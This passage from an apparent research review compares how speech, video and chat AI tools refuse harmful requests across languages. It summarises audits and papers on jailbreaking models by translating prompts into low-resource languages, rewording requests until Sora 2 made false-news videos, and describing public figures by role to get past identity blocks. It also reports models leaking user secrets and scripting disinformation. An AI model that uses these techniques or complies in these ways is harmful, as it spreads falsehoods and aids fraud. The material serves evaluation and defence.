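A better comparison would use the same sentences in both languages, with native speakers checking that each translation is as offensive as the original. People or a reliable judge would then have to assess what each recording contains.

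### Newer speech models

More recent tests of speech models have mostly used requests for harmful help or questions about stereotypes, rather than sentences to be read aloud verbatim. The difference between English and Chinese almost disappears in requests for help. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight speech models openly harmful spoken requests in both languages. GPT-4o-Audio refused 97.0% in English and 97.2% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Omni refused 98.2% and 97.8%. With clear recordings, the widest gap between the two languages for any model was about four percentage points.

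Results for written chat are similar. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of harmful prompts in every mix of languages tested, including some partly in Chinese. The 22 models in *PowerBench* (2026) refused requests in Chinese at about the average rate for eight languages.

These models are newer or larger than the ones in the reading test, which could explain the difference. The task could also explain it, because developers train models to withhold dangerous help, such as instructions for a crime, and a user who wants an insult read aloud already has the text.

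One part of *VoxSafeBench* comes closer to testing reading aloud. Wang and colleagues gave the models secrets, such as card numbers and passwords, and asked the models to repeat, format, check or save this information. GPT-4o-Audio had refused nearly every openly harmful request, but it disclosed these user-supplied secrets often, and less so in Chinese (56.1% of cases) than in English (65.8%).

Protection of private information, such as a person's health or relationships, could be much weaker in Chinese than in English. In recordings with varied speakers and background noise, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed such information in 22.3% of English cases and 68.0% of Chinese ones. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the cause, because the model recognised 72.5% of the Chinese items as private when asked directly. Wang and colleagues suspect uneven safety training but cannot confirm it because developers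 do not publish what their safety training data contains.

Gaps also exist between English and other languages with plenty of training data. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models with harmful requests and stereotypes that volunteers had recorded in their own voices. The items were largely parallel across languages, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the English comments and the Chinese posts. Models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in French, German, Italian and Spanish.

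Most of that difference came from models that anyone can download. Voxtral, one of the weakest, gave unsafe replies to as many as 28% of requests in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points more than in English. The three commercial models gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of requests or less in all five languages. A company that runs a downloadable model to save money may therefore get a larger safety gap between languages.

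Savoldi and colleagues also counted replies that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which was otherwise the safest of the eight models. Misunderstanding could also explain some of the low toxicity scores in the Chinese readings. Such misunderstanding offers little lasting protection, because a model that understands speech better will make fewer of these mistakes.

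Developers publish little that would help a customer compare safety across languages. Savoldi and colleagues looked at the documentation for 38 speech models and found safety tests for 11, only three of which covered any language besides English.

### Checking the text behind the audio

Many audio-language models produce a transcript along with the audio. A provider can run the transcript through a filter and withhold the recording if the filter flags it, rather than rely only on the model to refuse.

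The reading test also included hateful sentences disguised so that the requests looked harmless. One combination of disguises cut GPT-4o-mini-audio's refusals on the English comments to 13.6% of tries. OpenAI's moderation service, run on the model's own text, caught between 57% and 93% of the disguised requests, depending on the disguise.

The service caught 93% only with extra processing of the text before the check. Without it, the service caught 72% of sentences with the same disguise, and its best result for any disguise was 85%. The worst result was 57%, so more than four in ten sentences got through.

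The test of this defence was also small, using one model and the set of 62 English sentences. Each sentence contained a harmful word that a filter could react to, so hatred expressed without slurs might be harder to catch. The researchers did not try the check in Chinese or on harmless speech. They were surprised that OpenAI had not built such a simple check into its models.

Social media platforms can also check speech, but only after someone uploads it, and they normally have to transcribe it first because they receive only the audio. When the researchers transcribed the audio, the moderation service caught at least 66% of the disguised sentences, so working from a transcript did not obviously make detection worse. The provider's main advantage is that it can check the speech before the user has a chance to alter the recording, which users can do before posting so that transcription software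 gets the words wrong.

Looking for signs of synthetic speech was much less effective than checking the words. A leading deepfake detector identified at most 25% of the clips from GPT-4o-mini-audio as artificial.

A separate check can also help when a model can identify harmful material but does not refuse it. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini-3-Flash was given written English prompts designed to get round its safeguards. It classified 78.4% as unsafe when asked to judge them, but refused only 17.4% when asked to carry them out. A separate step that judged each prompt and could block it would use the model's existing ability to identify unsafe prompts.

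Such a check still has to work in the language of the speech. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a moderation system for voice products that transcribes speech and classifies the text. They trained the text classifier only on English, then tested it in 17 languages. Its F1 score was 0.862 in English and 0.621 in Chinese. Scores in the 16 languages other than English ranged from 0.562 in Hindi to 0.692 in French, so the Chinese score was not unusually low.

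Training on English raised the Chinese score, which had been only 0.462 for the underlying model. But the English score rose by more, from 0.657, so the gap widened. Kang and colleagues produced the versions in other languages by machine translation, which may have obscured what made some sentences harmful. They also translated only 1,350 of their 8,550 English items, so the English score may cover a different mix of material, and F1 is sensitive to that mix. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though English scored well above every other language.

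Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to handle transcription errors by converting its training text to speech and back, which introduced realistic mistakes. This raised its accuracy from 93.2% to 95.9% on recordings from an attempt to find weaknesses in ElevenLabs' speech generator. A provider that already has the model's text can skip transcription, but it still needs a classifier that works in each language it offers. An output check that relies on a classifier trained only in English will probably be weaker in Chinese, the language in which GPT-4o-mini-audio also refused less often.

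## False claims reworded and translated: NewsGuard's tests

A false news report can read exactly like a true one, whereas a hateful sentence is often recognisable from its words alone. To enforce a rule against false reports, a company therefore needs to check the script against the facts or detect that the customer means to deceive. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests how often AI tools repeat false claims when people ask about them or request them in different ways.

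Three NewsGuard audits bear on rewording and translation. In February 2026, two of three voice assistants wrote and read out about half of the false scripts NewsGuard requested. In October 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made videos for 11 of 20 false claims at the first request and for 16 after rewording. In early 2025, ten chatbots had their highest failure rates in Russian and Chinese, but that audit counted non-answers as failures, so it is weak evidence about enforcement.

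Sora 2 could generate talking people, so its audit is direct evidence about a persona tool. The assistants write the words they speak, so they are more like a persona tool that writes its own script than one that reads finished text. The language audit covered only written chat.

### One claim, three requests

NewsGuard keeps a database of false claims in circulation and the evidence against them. Its analysts usually put each claim to a tool in three ways. In a neutral question, they ask whether the claim is true. In a leading question, they treat it as true and ask for more details. In a malign request, they ask for something to spread, such as a radio script that presents the claim as fact. They then record whether the tool debunked the claim, avoided answering or repeated the falsehood.

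The three requests differ in framing, so they are not paraphrases of each other. A consistent check should treat paraphrases alike because they ask for the same thing in other words. A change of framing alters the stated purpose, in this case from asking whether something happened to requesting a broadcast announcing that it did. A good tool should answer the question and refuse the broadcast, so different results are not in themselves a fault.

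Only the malign requests test a usage policy. Asking whether a rumour is true breaks no rule, and a chatbot that wrongly confirms it has made a factual error. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, used only neutral and leading questions, in English, and found that six chatbots debunked state-backed falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. This measures the chatbots' accuracy but doesn't test whether they would write propaganda on request. Google also objected to the scoring, because many of the "failed" replies gave context and links.

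Framing matters less for a voice generator that reads finished text, because a customer who pastes in a script doesn't state a purpose that could be reframed. The customer can still paraphrase the script. When a language model drafts the script, both framing and paraphrasing can affect the result.

### Three talking assistants

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims: five each on health, US politics and global news, and five from foreign disinformation campaigns. They framed each claim in three ways, so each assistant received 60 prompts. The table shows how many times each assistant repeated a false claim.

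| Assistant | Neutral question | Leading question | Malign request | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Gemini Live | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Alexa+ | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |

The opening paragraph of *Risky AI* swaps the malign rates, giving 45% for ChatGPT Voice and 50% for Gemini Live. This must be a mistake, because the totals of 13 and 14 add up only with the figures in the table, which also match NewsGuard's chart as it appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. Either way, the two assistants differ by only one claim.

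Changing the framing had a large effect. ChatGPT Voice turned ten claims into scripts but repeated only one in answer to neutral questions, so at least nine of the ten were claims it had not repeated when asked neutrally. For Gemini Live, the figure was at least eight of nine. The declared purpose may not explain the whole effect, because some of NewsGuard's malign requests also include instructions meant to get round a tool's safeguards.

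Results also varied by subject. Across all three framings, Gemini Live repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT Voice in 5. On health, Gemini Live repeated one claim and ChatGPT Voice none. When asked for a radio segment calling the hepatitis B vaccine unsafe, ChatGPT Voice debunked the idea instead. Developers have probably put more work into vaccine myths, which have circulated for decades, than into recent rumours. However, five claims per subject is a very small sample.

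The assistants' overall rates do not suggest that speech is much worse than text. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, although it used different claims and covered a wider range of products.

### Why Alexa+ declined

Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told Blachez and colleagues that Alexa+ draws on news from partners including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local US newspapers. She also mentioned safeguards throughout the product but did not describe them. NewsGuard stressed the news partners and concluded that access to accurate sources can prevent an assistant from spreading false claims.

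That could explain why Alexa+ answered questions correctly, but it explains poorly why it refused the malign requests. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live seldom repeated the claims when asked neutrally, but wrote scripts for about half of them when the request was malign. Since a lack of facts was not their main problem, better access to facts is unlikely to be the whole reason Alexa+ refused. Amazon's software may check a requested script against the news before writing it, or it may refuse all mock news broadcasts.

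The audit did not include a request for a radio script about a true event, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. If Alexa+ refused that too, its perfect score would partly reflect its more limited functions. Twenty malign requests are also too few to show that it never complies. A tool that complied with one in ten would still decline all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

Earlier results suggest that access to news is not enough. In NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), 11 chatbots repeated false claims 30.9% of the time, even though several could search the web. Open web search differs from a feed from established newspapers, however, and can return the sites that publish the falsehoods. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the question because it licenses its claims database and reliability ratings to AI companies,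 which is a reason to be more cautious about its explanation than about its counts.

### Rewording requests to Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 in an app that turned a short written description into a ten-second video with sound. Two weeks later, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tried it on the 20 newest false claims in NewsGuard's database. They left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI had said it would not depict public figures. They stated each false claim as something for Sora to show and, if it refused, tried up to two other wordings.

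Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 false claims on the first attempt and for five more after rewording, for a total of 16, or 80%. In most of the videos, an apparent newsreader delivered the falsehood. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about election fraud in Moldova.

This audit comes closest to a test of paraphrase, but it mixes paraphrase with framing. Some of the new versions replaced words likely to trigger a filter with neutral equivalents, which keeps the meaning. Others asked for a news report about the claim, which changes the request. Rubinson and Chomnalez give no separate figures for the two kinds of change.

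The analysts also don't report resubmitting any refused request unchanged, so it is unclear how many of the five successes came from the rewording. In the 2024 test of politicians' voices, Invideo AI accepted an identical request on the second attempt, and Sora may have been similarly inconsistent. More than two attempts per claim might have produced more videos, although Sora might have refused some of the remaining four claims every time.

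Two of those four were health claims, one linking Tylenol to autism and the other linking COVID-19 vaccines to cancer. The other two were that Israel had staged an attack on a British synagogue and that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. NewsGuard could not tell why Sora refused these four and not the rest. NewsGuard also found three viral Sora videos that people were citing as proof that police had pepper-sprayed antifa protesters, so other users had evidently generated scenes much like the one Sora refused to make for NewsGuard.

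The videos got past several checks. OpenAI's safety documentation for Sora 2 describes classifiers that examine the prompt, the video frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. Most such classifiers have little to flag when a calm newsreader announces an invented policy, unless they check the announcement against the facts. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's rules already prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse.

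OpenAI also had safeguards that did not depend on how a prompt was worded. Every video carried a visible moving watermark and hidden data about its origin, and Felix said internal search tools could trace a video back to Sora. NewsGuard removed the visible watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, but this left some blurring. Many viewers seem to have believed the three viral videos even with the watermark still in place.

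### Public figures described but not named

Sora blocked prompts that named a well-known head of state. On 10 October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez referred to him by his role instead, and Sora produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same request failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October, and similar descriptions of two other famous men also failed. OpenAI may have started blocking such descriptions in those few days, or the first attempt may have succeeded by chance.

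This was a true paraphrase, since the description identified the same person as the name. One success in a handful of attempts is too little to estimate a miss rate, but it shows that an identity rule can depend on wording when the customer describes a person in text. A blocked-voice list like the one at ElevenLabs avoids this problem by comparing recordings. A video company could similarly check the finished frames for the faces of people it has promised to protect.

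OpenAI's rules on likeness required consent from the start. Users could record their own face and voice through a feature called cameo and decide who else could put them in videos. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company also restricted all video uploads and uploads of photos showing realistic people. But Sora still generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. In a joint statement with Cranston, talent agencies and the US actors' union, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

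Depicting dead people was a separate problem because they can't opt in. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and promised tighter safeguards for historical figures after his daughter, Bernice King, objected to demeaning videos.

By 2026, OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters" and given their owners more control. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, people could withdraw access to their likeness at any time, see every video that used it, including other users' drafts, and switch on stricter limits against embarrassing scenes or major changes to their appearance. OpenAI still blocked public figures unless they used the feature themselves. It also allowed videos made from photos of people, which SecurityBrief Asia reported were moderated more strictly than characters. OpenAI's description gives no figures for how often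 the blocks worked.

Customers can no longer use the Sora app. OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026, and a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) referred to growing demand for computing power and a focus on research for robotics. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April 2026 for the app and website and 24 September for the service that let other companies build on Sora. The October 2025 figures therefore describe an early version of a discontinued product, before OpenAI made most of its changes to the likeness rules.

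### Ten chatbots in seven languages

Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat, in seven languages.

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51.33% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43.33% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 38.67% |
| French | 34.33% |

In the table in NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), chatbots did better in French and Italian than in English, and about as well in German as in English. The table therefore doesn't support the report's general claim that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English.

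Failures in this audit include non-answers as well as false claims. A non-answer doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a rumour is true, but declining is a success for a company trying to stop its tool from writing propaganda. The published rates for each language combine false claims and non-answers, so a high rate in Russian could mean more falsehoods, more refusals or both.

NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that the ten chatbots repeated false claims 40.33% of the time and gave non-answers 21.67% of the time, for a failure rate of 62%. Non-answers were common enough at the time that a difference in their rate could in principle account for the entire 12-percentage-point gap between Russian and English in the language audit.

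Counting non-answers as failures can reverse a trend. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), citing NewsGuard's figures, reported that the share of replies containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. The Decoder reported that non-answers fell from 31% to zero over the same year. By the language audit's definition, which counts both, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, even though the share of replies with false claims nearly doubled.

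A later comparison had the same complication. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

NewsGuard attributes the high Russian and Chinese rates to the material available in those languages, where state media dominate and independent reporting is scarcer. A more recent audit supports this explanation better because it counts false claims separately. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots the same questions in English and Mandarin about ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

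Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency. The chatbot had relied on different sources in the two languages, which is a separate problem from a filter that can't process the language.

Some chatbots repeated more falsehoods in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated more in English. The subject of the claim mattered more than the language. In English, the rate was 15% for claims about the West and 33% for claims about Taiwan, which gets less international coverage.

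The 24% and 33% figures exclude malign requests, so they measure accuracy rather than enforcement. Lin and Blachez describe one malign request, which asked Pi for a post repeating a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. Pi refused in English. In Mandarin, it also didn't write the post, but it replied with a slogan about Taiwan belonging to China. An enforcement test would count both replies as successes, although the Mandarin one is concerning.

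### Framing and language in the same test

*Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports an April 2026 audit that tested the chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran, using all three framings in both English and French. This allows a direct comparison between the effects of framing and translation. The table shows how many of the ten claims Le Chat repeated.

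| Language | Neutral question | Leading question | Malign request |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| French | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Replacing neutral questions with malign requests added seven falsehoods in English and eight in French. Translating the prompts into French added at most one. The difference between the languages is too small to mean much, and an earlier audit found a larger one in the opposite direction. In July 2025, Le Chat repeated false claims about France and its president 58.3% of the time in English and 39.58% in French.

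The voice assistants ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live mostly resisted leading questions but repeated false claims when asked for a script. Le Chat accepted most of the false premises in leading questions, sometimes citing websites set up to spread Russian propaganda. Training it to refuse malicious requests would not fix that, because a user could ask a leading question, get a confident false account and paste it into a voice generator without asking for anything that a usage policy forbids.

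English, French and the other five languages in the 2025 audit all have plenty of training material, so evidence about low-resource languages has to come from other research on refusals.

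## Refusals by language models in low-resource languages

Language models refuse harmful requests less often in many low-resource languages than in English, but the gap depends heavily on the model. Some small downloadable models refuse almost everything in English and almost nothing in Somali. Commercial models usually have smaller gaps, and a few refuse less often in English. The tests below used written text, so they are only indirect evidence about voice and avatar generators.

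Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English. When they translated the requests into four low-resource languages, the safeguards failed on 79% of them in at least one of those languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

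Translation alone now seems less effective at getting past commercial models' refusals. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with a maximum of 17.4% in isiZulu. But they used only 47 prompts, too few to detect a moderate difference between languages.

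Marx and Dunaiski compare their low rates with 83.49% for Swahili in 2023, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement. Deng and colleagues reported an average of 14.92% for ChatGPT across three low-resource languages with translation alone, so no single language can have reached 83%. The 83.49% must come from Deng and colleagues' other experiment, which combined translation with a second kind of attack.

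### Separating the causes of a failure

A model might fail more often in Swahili because it handles the language badly, because a few of the prompts are unusually difficult in Swahili, or because it is weak in every language. An overall failure rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them. They used the 315 harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues had collected, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They submitted every version ten times to 16 commercial models, most of them at four randomness settings. The 61 combinations of model and setting produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and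 5 as safe.

Their statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the AI models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

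| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness | Model |
| δ | Adjustment to robustness in a particular language | Model and language |
| β | Difficulty of the prompt in English | Prompt |
| γ | General difficulty of the language | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

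English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

Suppose α is 1 and a model with a robustness of 3 receives an English prompt with a difficulty of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model fails 12% of the time. If the difference falls to 1, it fails 27% of the time. That can happen in several ways (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | θ | δ | β | γ | τ | Failure rate |
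|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, in English | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Less robust model, in English | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Model that is weaker in this language | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Language that is harder for all models | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Prompt that is harder in this language | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% |

The last four rows have the same failure rate, but the failures may need different remedies. A company could replace a model that is weak everywhere, but a single difficult prompt may only need a better translation or a few training examples.

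The causes can be told apart when many models answer many prompts. All models do worse on most prompts in a given language if γ is high, but on only one prompt if τ is high. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them and that most other values of τ were small.

The results for individual prompts depend partly on using English as the reference language. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other reference languages, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. The ranking of the models changed much less.

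Language alone was a poor predictor of whether a response would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, a prediction based only on the language ranked them correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A prediction based only on the language model did so 70% of the time, and the full statistical model did so 94% of the time.

### Models that do worse in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was higher in English than in any other language. These 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. OpenAI's models more often had their highest failure rate in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would suggest.

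The 22 configurations include the same models at different settings. Counting each model once gives six out of 16. Grok failed most often by far, responding unsafely to 22.0% of English requests, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok models that do not reason before answering responded unsafely to 35.4% of English requests. DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time across the ten languages, so its reversal probably matters much less in practice.

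The prompts were translated from English, which may have weakened them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the reversal, because weaker prompts should have made every company's models look safer in other languages. They also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations when they used a second set of prompts.

The scoring might also have favoured low-resource languages, since a vague answer with no usable detail counts as safe. However, the researchers read 300 prompts and responses from the affected configurations and found that the models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in low-resource languages. They don't know the cause, but suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

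### The largest gaps

The two largest gaps for individual prompts were in Swahili and Bengali, both for the same question about stealing a car. That question accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. At least one of these is partly a translation error, because the Bengali version asks about warming up a car. Answering that version is harmless, so some of the recorded failures may not be real ones.

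Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in crimes involving physical objects, especially theft and weapons. Theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.02, but this depends heavily on the car question. Without its seven highest entries, theft averages about 2.1, slightly below harassment and discrimination (both 2.17). The averages for weapons (2.70) and fraud (2.78) are still somewhat higher. Fraud matters most for persona tools, but its average is based on only ten entries.

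Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, where 44% and 34% of the prompts outside the 40 chosen for comparison had an extra gap larger than the general effect of the language. In the other seven languages, the figure was between 17% and 27%. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on some of the ten tries and answering it on others.

Bad translations explain some of the most extreme cases but only about 1% of the overall variation in gaps. Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers. A request about a local institution could cause similar problems for a model trained mainly on American examples.

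### Whether a garbled answer is safe

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may write nonsense or answer a different question. Such an answer passes a safety test that counts harmful answers but fails one that counts refusals. In 2023, about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were too unclear to count as either compliance or refusal, according to Yong and colleagues.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. It used a third label for replies that missed the point of the request without refusing it.

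| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Refusals, English | Refusals, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks equally safe in English and the African languages if only harmful answers are counted, but much less reliable in the African languages if refusals are counted too. In those languages, 44.0% of its replies, twice the English share, were off target, meaning they were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

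The two Grok models also gave harmful answers less often in the African languages than in English, but for different reasons. Grok-4 refused more often, which supports the finding that its weakness in English is real. Grok-4.3 refused about as often as in English, but more of its replies were off-target.

Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers for misunderstanding and found it in only 2.2% of answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Removing these answers changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. But they counted any answer that engaged with the content as understanding, so they could have missed answers that misread part of the request.

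Misunderstanding is much more common in small models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch a web page containing help with a harmful request, and examined why some of the answers were harmless. When four small downloadable models answered in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their harmless answers were real refusals. In another 79.2%, the model cited language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer. Among the larger and commercial models, at least 70% of the harmless answers were refusals in every language tested.

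The small models often failed to identify the aim of requests in low-resource languages. When asked to summarise a request's aim in English, they succeeded 99.2% of the time for English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% for requests in four low-resource languages. An AI judge sorted the harmless answers and no human checked its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A garbled answer is safe only because a fraudster can't use it. It doesn't show that the model enforces a rule, and the protection weakens as models improve. Garbled answers also make a tool useless to honest customers, who are likely to demand a better model. Tests are more informative if they report refusals, harmful answers and failed answers separately.

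### Why refusals weaken

Developers mainly use English examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but models learn other languages from the much broader text used in their initial training. A model can therefore learn a language well enough to answer a harmful request in it without learning to refuse that request. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues also found more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages.

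The most direct evidence about what happens inside a model comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which tested three small downloadable models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The models rarely refused harmless requests in either group.

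A model processes each prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. They scored the harmfulness of each new prompt by measuring how far its activations point in that direction.

In most of the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, so the models had some internal information about the harm. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages and less often reached the level at which the models refuse. This is like a filter that ranks scripts correctly but has its blocking threshold set too high for one language.

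The researchers then built a small classifier that reads these internal signals and strengthens or removes the refusal signal as needed. They adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Before this, the models refused harmful requests in those languages about 34 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Afterwards, the difference was 54.5 points, a substantial improvement but still well short of their performance in English.

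In some languages, the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts may be too weak for adding a refusal signal to work well. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested the downloadable model Qwen2.5-14B with harmful requests. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts formed much less distinct groups inside the model in Bashkir and Tajik than in English. With the English refusal signal added, the model still failed to refuse 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, but only 1% in Belarusian.

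These findings are compatible because two groups of prompts can overlap heavily overall and still differ on average along one direction. Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, including any garbled ones, so these figures probably overstate how often the model gave usable harmful help.

Similarity to a better-resourced language does not guarantee protection. Belarusian is close to Russian, which may help explain its lower failure rate, but Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian and had the highest rate. Tajik is written in the Cyrillic alphabet, unlike Persian in Iran, so the model's training on Persian may help less.

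The choice of model can matter as much as the language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals of 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size, both refused every prompt in English. In Somali, Llama refused 7% and Gemma refused 60%.

### What more training can achieve

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve refusals in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. The remedies fall into three groups: better training data, training that carries safe behaviour from one language to another, and direct changes to the parts of a model that affect refusals.

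One project reported a 99% reduction in toxic output in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Singlish is so close to English, however, that this result is weak evidence of what would work in a language such as Tajik. Another project found that 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, which suggests that a company could improve a model's performance in a language without an enormous dataset. The studies use different models and measures, so their gains are not directly comparable.

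Additional training can also make a model less safe. In one study, researchers taught smaller models to copy the refusals of a larger one, but ambiguous refusals in the training data raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Another study found that teaching a model a new language could weaken its safety training even when all the new material was harmless. So a company that adapts a downloadable model for customers in a new market would need to retest the model's refusals in every language the company offers.

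Lemofouet and colleagues found little validation of the remedies in African languages, and they expect only marginal gains while the initial training data contains so little text in those languages. Aziz and colleagues report somewhat more encouraging results. Their method helped in several languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, although it worked better for some models than others.

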